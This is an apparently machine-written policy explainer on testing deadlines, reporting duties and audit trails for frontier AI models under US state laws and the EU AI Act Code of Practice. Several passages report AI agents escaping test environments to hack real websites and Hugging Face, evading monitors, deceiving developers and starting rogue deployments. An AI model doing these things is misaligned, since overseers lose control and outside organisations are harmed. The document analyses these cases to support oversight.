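# Deadlines and Audit Trails for Pre-Release Safety Evaluations of AI Models

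## What are deadlines and audit trails meant to achieve in AI safety testing?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually doing some of this testing before anyone outside the company can use the model. These pre-release evaluations may measure a capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, or a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons. Developers at first ran them because they had promised to, but legislators have begun to turn those promises into legal requirements with deadlines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that centre on safety frameworks, and the European Union has its own rules. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which risks it tests for, what results would be alarming, and how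 it would respond.

A deadline is meant to ensure that testing happens while it can still affect the decision to release a model. An audit trail is a dated, tamper-evident record of the testing, kept so that others can check that it happened in time.

### What the tests look like

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It requires every signatory to assess risks including biological attack, cyber attack and loss of control.

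In biology, the worry is that a model could make it much easier for someone to produce or release a pathogen. A tester might ask the model why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, as a novice would ask an experienced colleague, and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its biology tests on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026. The dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and miclchen spot-checked, so its figures may contain errors.

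To test for cyber risk, a tester tells an agent (a model that can run commands and use tools by itself) to break into a copy of a company network, and scores it on how far it gets. The copy has to be properly sealed off from the internet, and this has gone wrong. In 2026, agents undergoing hacking tests attacked the websites of real businesses and governments, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

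Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. To test for this risk, a tester might give an agent a long task on a monitored computer and see whether it tries to get around the monitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, studied a version of this risk by asking whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

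Several people inside a company review a test result before the public sees any of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, under which staff evaluate the model before deployment and the results go to a launch review. If the model exceeds what Amazon calls a Critical Capability Threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then review the proposed safeguards and decide whether to deploy the model. The assessment found no clear mention of anyone whose role is to challenge management during this process.

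Such a route ends with the system card (some companies call it a model card), the developer's public report on one model. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, calls the step before it "selective disclosure", which seems fair because the company decides what the card includes. System cards can still be very detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one that had thirteen pages on tests of a model's ability to do AI research.

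### Testing, finishing in time and disclosing

Mandatory testing can include a duty to test a model, a duty to finish the test before release and a duty to disclose the result. These duties are better treated separately, because a law can impose any one of them without the others.

Under EU rules, a developer could test a model thoroughly and on time while the public learned very little. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to perform model evaluations, but on its own it would arguably let them do so a month after release. The deadline comes from the Code, under which signatories complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They then send the results in a confidential Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary"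 to assess or reduce the risks.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less can complete the report with items that require no testing, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A larger developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, so the publication date is also its testing deadline. However, the developer carries out these assessments under its own framework. If the framework does not call for a particular test, the developer can publish a truthful report on time that leaves it out.

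According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required risk assessments and safeguards before release, subject to third-party auditing, and would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly's analysts described its successor, SB 53, as taking a "very light-touch approach".

The distinction between testing and disclosing matters because outsiders cannot tell which duty a company has missed. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card covering only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) reported that they could find no public safety results for Pro. They suspected that OpenAI had tested it less fully than Thinking,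 but had no way to find out. They later corrected themselves, saying that Pro is probably the same underlying model with more computing power spent on each answer. If so, the Thinking card may cover much of the risk. However, OpenAI had tested the "pro" version of GPT-5 separately on biology, on the grounds that the extra computing power could raise its scores.

### Deadlines, gates and records

A deadline can be event-triggered, meaning it depends on something the developer does, usually releasing a model, or it can be a calendar deadline, set for a fixed date or interval. SB 53 contains both. Its transparency report is due at deployment, and large developers must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. Developers' voluntary policies had already addressed timing before SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments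 about when and how often to test, whether during training, before deployment or after it.

An event-triggered deadline has the advantage of falling before customers get the model, but the developer controls the event and can dispute whether it has happened. Calendar deadlines avoid that problem but can miss a model altogether. Mahajan and the co-author guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on December 11, 2025, led the world on some biology tasks until a competitor overtook it on February 5, 2026. A six-monthly report could easily have fallen outside those eight weeks.

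A developer that misses a deadline may owe a fine while its model stays on sale. A market-access condition is stricter because the developer may not sell the product until it has filed the required tests or documents, or until a regulator has accepted them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving from filing towards acceptance under the name "release gate regulation". Companies would first share their safety results with the authorities. In time, regulators could decide whether to authorise deployment, and ask for more tests or safeguards where the evidence fell short.

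When a model's release requires a regulator's approval, the regulator's timetable matters as much as the developer's. Without a deadline, a slow office can hold up a safe model indefinitely, but if approval is automatic once a deadline passes, an understaffed office lets through models that nobody has examined. SB 53 does set some dates for officials. From January 1, 2027, for instance, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of serious incidents, and the Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still fit, but neither requirement obliges an official to read a particular model's report before its release.

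An audit trail records which test the developer ran on which version of the model, who ran it, what the result was and who acted on it. In an audit, someone other than the people who did the work checks whether that record is true and whether the developer followed the rules. Evaluators and auditors do different jobs, though news coverage tends to use both words for the same people. For example, an outside laboratory that measures a model's hacking skill has done an evaluation, but it has not checked whether the company finished its own tests by the due date.

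### One model over ninety days

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0. Staff begin to use it on day 10, selected customers get a preview on day 40, the public gets it on day 60, and the developer issues an update on day 90.

| Day | Event | Duty that could fall here | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends | Test for dangerous capabilities; secure the model against theft | Misbehaviour during training |
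| 10 | Internal use begins | Finish a first round of tests; start regular reports on internal use | Uses that staff find later |
| 40 | Customer preview | Finish the full tests, if a preview counts as release | The previous thirty days of internal use |
| 60 | Public release | Finish the full tests; publish or file the results | Fifty days of internal use and twenty of preview |
| 90 | Update | Repeat the tests and amend the report | Changes too small to trigger the duty |

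Most of the argument about timing concerns the first forty days. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues against relying on release-day tests. Testing a car or a toy before sale makes sense because it mainly endangers the customer, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might secretly misuse it, or the model might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. A test due on day 60 does nothing about these earlier risks. The developer can withdraw a model from customers in an afternoon, but this doesn't fully undo the exposure because the trained model can still be stolen. METR called pre-release testing likely necessary but insufficient on its own, and also wanted dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use, which here means by about day 10. Periodic reports can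 also come too late. If a three-month reporting period began on day 0, the first report would arrive around day 90, a month after release.

Whether the preview on day 40 counts as deployment depends on why the selected customers have access. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. The report seems to be due on day 40 if the customers are using the model for their ordinary work, and is due on day 60 if they are there to find faults. A developer short of time would therefore have some reason to describe them as testers.

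Outside testers also need time. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, as miclchen notes, so testers would have to start by day 32 to finish by day 60, or by day 12 if the preview counts as release. In practice, the time they get varies. According to miclchen's list, METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The version testers examine may also differ from the one that goes on sale, so a complete record has to identify both.

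What a developer must do on day 90 depends on what counts as a change to the model. Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies. Some changes involve no update to the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployed system may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete.

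### Why the developer's incentives matter

If biology tests delay a release by two weeks, the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, while most of the harm from releasing an unsafe model would fall on other people. The developer also chooses most of the tests and holds the results. Even a team acting in good faith will tend to find reasons why a shorter test is adequate when a longer one would delay the launch.

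A common deadline could ease competitive pressure, since a careful company would no longer fall behind less careful competitors. A California Senate press release gave this as one reason for SB 53, saying that the bill would turn voluntary testing commitments into law and so "establish a level playing field".

Bringing in outside evaluators does not remove the problem either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. This pressure can exist even when companies do not pay the evaluator. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It still acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the 2026 exercise. METR let companies withdraw silently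 and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### From a duty to a change in conduct

Any law of this kind relies on five steps, each depending on the one before: a duty, a record, detection, a penalty and changed conduct. Suppose the developer in the example releases its model on day 60 with the biology tests half done, finishes them on day 75, and lets readers of the system card assume that all the tests were complete at launch. The law must first have set day 60 as the deadline for the tests. There must also be a record that the developer could not have secretly changed, showing that the tests ran until day 75. Someone with the power to act must then see it.

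Critics of SB 53 concentrate on how violations would be detected. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They say the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. But they also say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which concedes a good part of ARI's point. They add that the records can serve as evidence for later policy. The records must be true for this to work, even if nobody is punished.

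The penalty has to be large enough to deter a company that knows it might not be caught. If releasing fifteen days early is worth $30 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, a company that cared only about money would wait only if the penalty exceeded $300 million. These figures are invented, and real companies also worry about lawsuits, their reputation and their own staff, so a smaller penalty may well be enough.

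The change in conduct is the hardest link to observe. After a fine, the developer might start its biology tests on day 5 next time, or it might replace them with a shorter set that it can always finish by day 60. Both would look like better compliance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says an evaluation's value depends on whether its findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards. By that standard, only the earlier start is likely to be an improvement, provided the developer is also willing to postpone the launch when the results are bad.

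## What must developers publish, and when, under American state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, came first, and lawmakers in the other two states borrowed heavily from it. This section therefore starts with its text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

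SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Failing to test a model for racial bias, for example, would not violate the law.

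### Which developers the law covers

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold.

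The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Because the threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become large only on January 1, 2028, and until then it could release models with the shorter report. Lawmakers had raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

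The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

### A framework the developer writes for itself

Every large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The statute requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when test results show they are needed, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. One topic bears directly on timing, because the framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

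SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own document, and a large developer that breaks it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not name any test that a developer must run, any result that would block a release, or any number of days that testing must last. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

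Suppose one company's framework promises to finish all biology tests at least 14 days before release, while a rival's promises "appropriate testing before deployment". The first company violates the law if it finishes ten days before release, but the rival can finish the night before and probably comply. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to use the vaguer wording. Companies have some reason to be specific, since anyone can compare the published frameworks and criticise a weak one, but this pressure is likely to be weakest for details such as testing dates, which few readers would notice.

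The developer can also change the framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. The clause does not require publication before the change takes effect. A developer could apparently drop a test on June 1, release a model on June 5 and announce the change on July 1. A court might take a stricter view, because the developer also has a general duty to publish the framework that applies to its models.

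### What is due at release

A large developer's transparency report, due by the time of deployment, must cover its risk assessments and their results, and summarise how far outside evaluators took part and what other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all of this.

The report must give the model's release date, but it need not give the date of any test. A developer that finished testing a month before release and one that finished the same day could publish reports that look the same. Even a reader who trusts the report completely can't always tell from it whether the developer tested early enough to affect the decision to release.

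A separate ban on false statements fills part of this gap. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and large developers also may not make them about whether they followed their frameworks. A company could violate this ban by implying that its tests were complete at launch when they were still running, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

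### When a model counts as deployed or modified

The due date depends on the meaning of "deploy", which the statute defines as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a single customer access counts, and so does releasing the weights, since outsiders can then copy and modify the model. Even extensive use by the developer's own staff does not count.

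The statute exempts access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, but it is unclear whose purpose matters. A bank might join a preview to have the model write its software, while the developer admits the bank mainly to collect reports of problems. It is also unclear whether a sister company is a third party. The statute defines affiliates but uses the term only for adding up revenue.

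"Substantially modified" has no statutory definition. A large developer sets the criteria in its own framework, so it effectively decides which changes trigger its deadline. It could adopt a measurable rule, such as any update that raises the model's score on a hacking test by a given amount, or it could leave the decision to its managers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report when they substantially modify a model, but they don't have to write a framework, so neither the law nor a framework defines the term for them.

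GPT-5.4 Pro is especially hard to classify. If it is the same underlying model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI arguably modified nothing and may not have needed to publish a separate report for Pro.

### Internal use, incidents and redactions

Before deployment, large developers' main reporting duty is to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any risk assessments on internal use. A developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, and the statute does not require the office to agree. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from public records requests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this confidentiality among the late concessions to opponents, since an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public.

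A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly may report an incident much later than a careful one would and still meet the deadline.

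Most events that would worry a safety researcher are not critical safety incidents under the statute. Theft of the weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to events that cause actual harm, again in response to opposition.

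Under SB 53, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 has no other retention rule for test evidence, so a developer that redacts a paragraph about a biology test must keep the paragraph, but SB 53 does not require it to keep the underlying logs.

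### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, praised that version because it required reasonable safeguards and directed companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Lawmakers repealed it in March 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a text closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the new text as effective on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the penalty cap at $1 million per violation.

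New York and California differ in who can update the rules. California's lawmakers struck out the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department recommends changes each year. New York's act has a section on rulemaking authority, and PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers.

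Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Unlike the other two states' frontier laws, it will require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and framework and audit duties begin a year later. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so a company that operates nationally can't rely on California's 15-day deadline.

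The California entries below are based on the statute. The New York and Illinois entries are based largely on summaries by lawyers, journalists and legislators. Points marked "unconfirmed" need to be checked against the enacted text.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
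| Trigger for the public report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Broadly as in California; exact wording unconfirmed | Deploying a new or substantially modified model |
| Due date | Before or at deployment | Broadly as in California; exact wording unconfirmed | Before deployment |
| Recipient | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries and incidents | The public; state recipient of filings unconfirmed | The public; state emergency management agency for internal-use summaries; that agency and the Attorney General for incidents |
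| Retention of records | Five years for redacted information | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation; any higher cap for repeat violations unconfirmed | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Illinois due date comes from LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which summarises the bill as requiring reports "before deploying" a model. If that wording is exact, a developer that publishes at the moment of release would meet California's deadline but miss the one in Illinois. But a one-line summary is weak evidence that the deadlines differ, because the Illinois act follows California's so closely.

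Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. That seems right for the publication requirements, because readers in every state can see a system card posted on a website.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of these laws argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good testing rules. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If California had fixed a list of tests in 2025, developers might still be running tests that no longer suited their models, and a company that passed could claim the state's approval.

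Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Some contributors now work for bodies with a stake in the law, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports.

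Officials must be able to compare developers' results for the evidence to be useful. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its operative clauses let each developer choose its own thresholds and tests, so the required reports are not standardised. If one company measures how much its model helps novices in a laboratory and another uses a multiple-choice exam, a regulator will struggle to tell which model is more dangerous.

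Critics want SB 53 to require more than disclosure. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores the law on ten principles and rates it no higher than "partial" on any of them. It rates the law "vague" on safety, accountability and reliability, partly because SB 53 does not require independent audits, traceability or continued validation of models over time. It also marks the law down for lacking rules on intellectual property in training data, which has little to do with whether a company tested for catastrophic risk. The lack of a traceability requirement is much more relevant here, because an outsider needs a traceable record to check when a test took place.

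Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company could publish one saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Even if a company found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, SB 53 would not itself require it to reduce that risk. The developer must describe in its framework how it applies safeguards, and must follow that framework, but the protection this gives depends on what the developer wrote.

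ARI's paper argues against copying SB 53 into federal law, and part of its argument applies only there. It accepts that California's legislature can amend a statute fairly easily, whereas Congress may take years. SB 53 is therefore easier to defend as a first state law, except for its weakness on timing, which lawmakers could have fixed without prescribing any tests. They could have required developers to publish the start and end dates of each assessment and the model version tested. That requirement would have suited a disclosure law and added very little work for developers.

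### Changes proposed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's disclosure rules didn't cover the event because they define an incident narrowly, but OpenAI revealed it anyway, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

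In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that developers are still training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. These changes would strengthen SB 53's coverage of the period before deployment, where the law is weakest. But as Constantin describes the request, OpenAI did not ask for a minimum testing period or an earlier deadline for dangerous-capability tests.

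California's proposals go much further. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations from a state report prepared with outside experts. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment. This would reverse the central choice in SB 53, which lets developers comply by keeping promises they wrote themselves. It would also require some testing before release, although the headline proposals set no minimum number of days and leave open whether an unfinished test would block a launch.

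The report's advisers also want to cut the 15-day incident deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They suggest that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers would no longer choose who examines them.

California's latest AI safety proposals were not yet law in early December 2026. On December 1, Governor Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for newly drafted bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. The new legislature was due to be sworn in on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on standards and independent verification. A special session would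 let the laws take effect immediately, but Becerra would probably be the one to decide whether to call it.

### The federal position

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report safety-test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and sets no legally enforceable filing deadline.

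Federal testing has also relied on voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In May 2026 the administration was considering a plan to give officials early access to new models, though a review would not necessarily have stopped a release.

Trump also signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. Such an order can direct federal agencies, but overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, as Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. In late 2026, he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon and saw a court challenge as the bigger threat. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate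 them, and a developer can then meet its state incident-reporting duties by following the federal standards.

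## What must developers file with the European Union, and when?

While the American state laws rely mainly on publication, most of what a developer reports about its tests in the European Union goes confidentially to the AI Office. The EU AI Act sets few deadlines for these filings, and most of the deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

### The Act and the Code

The Act's heaviest duties cover general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU rules but not the Californian ones.

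Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the main safety duties for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from attackers, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission about the model, and Article 53 requires them to document its tests. Only the notification has a deadline in days. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that a company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

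Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must keep its test documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. These duties do not expressly require the developer to send its test results to the office before release.

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which lists Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as chairs and vice-chairs. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer meets Article 55. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

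### From notification to release

Suppose a developer decides on January 4, 2027, to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and plans to release it in the EU on September 1. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computing needs before the main training run, so the notification may arrive before training starts. The developer can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

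A signatory must confirm its safety framework, which means getting the required internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The two-week rule matters when a developer realises late that its model will cross the threshold. If a developer planning a September 1 launch notified the Commission on August 10, the four-week period would end after the launch, so the framework would be due on August 18.

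During training, the signatory runs lighter tests at points set in its framework, such as a certain date or amount of computing power. These tests offer some protection before release, but the signatory chooses the points, and the tests can be automated ones that fall short of the Code's full standard.

If a signatory judges the risks unacceptable after its full risk assessment, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment before releasing the model. SB 53 has no such rule. However, the signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office does not have to approve that decision.

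The Model Report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. A developer can therefore file it on launch day, which leaves officials no time to read it before the release. Officials may still know a good deal by then, because the AI Office already holds technical discussions with providers about compliance.

The AI Office can also let a signatory file up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The signatory must promptly send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but the detailed test results can wait until the extended deadline. The assessment itself is still due before release. However, an official who receives the results after launch may struggle to tell whether the company tested late or only wrote up the results late, because the Code does not expressly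 require the report to give the date of each test.

| Date in the example | What is due | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 18, 2027 | Notification to the Commission | Act: two weeks after the developer knows the model will cross the threshold |
| February 15 | Confirmed safety framework | Code: four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| February 22 | Unredacted framework to the AI Office | Code: five business days after confirmation |
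| August 4 | Start of full evaluations, if testers get 20 business days | Code: suggested period |
| September 1 | Full risk assessment and Model Report | Code: by market placement |
| September 22 | Full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | Code: 15 business days |
| March 1, 2028 | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable | Code: every six months, with exceptions |
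| September 1, 2028 | Review of the framework | Code: every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise |
| September 1, 2037 | End of the minimum period for keeping test documentation | Code: ten years after market placement |

### What counts as placing a model on the market

"Placing on the market" means first making the model available on the EU market. A developer that launches in the United States in June and in the EU in September must therefore publish its Californian report in June, but has until September to file its Model Report.

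Internal use is harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for some purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose European staff start working with an assistant built on the new model could therefore reach its deadline well before the public launch, unlike in California. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so whether the deadline applies may depend on what the staff do with the assistant.

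### After release

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Possible causes include further training, new tools and more computing power spent on each answer. This makes a product like GPT-5.4 Pro easier to handle than in California. The signatory only has to decide whether the extra computing power materially undermines its safety case, and nobody has to decide whether the product is a separate model.

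The requirement to complete a new assessment before sale applies only to changes the developer makes deliberately. If outside researchers find a better way to bring out a model's hacking skills, for example, the developer only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". The six-monthly update limits how long the developer can wait, but no such update is required if the model's capabilities and behaviour are unchanged, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

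The Code turns the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into four deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

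Unlike California, the Code requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, and they have five days to do so. The same deadline would probably apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since the Code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life, including during internal tests.

Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years, and descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. This is convenient for the company but weakens the audit trail, because a file compiled on request may leave out something that mattered at the time. The Code's Transparency chapter is stricter about a separate set of technical documents, which signatories must protect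 from unauthorised changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What a Model Report must contain

The central part of a Model Report is the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. This argument must include the safety margins used, the conditions under which it would fail, and an account of how the developer decided to go ahead. The developer must also describe the model, its intended behaviour, its safeguards and security, and the plans for developing it over the next six months.

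The report must contain all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers try to draw out the model's full abilities.

Developers must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can reveal problems that the score alone would not. For example, if a model scores 10% on a hacking test, and three of the five samples show it failing because a tool in the test environment was broken, an official could suspect that the score understates the model's ability. Five samples are too few to estimate how often such faults occur, but the AI Office can ask for more.

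### Minimum standards and explanations

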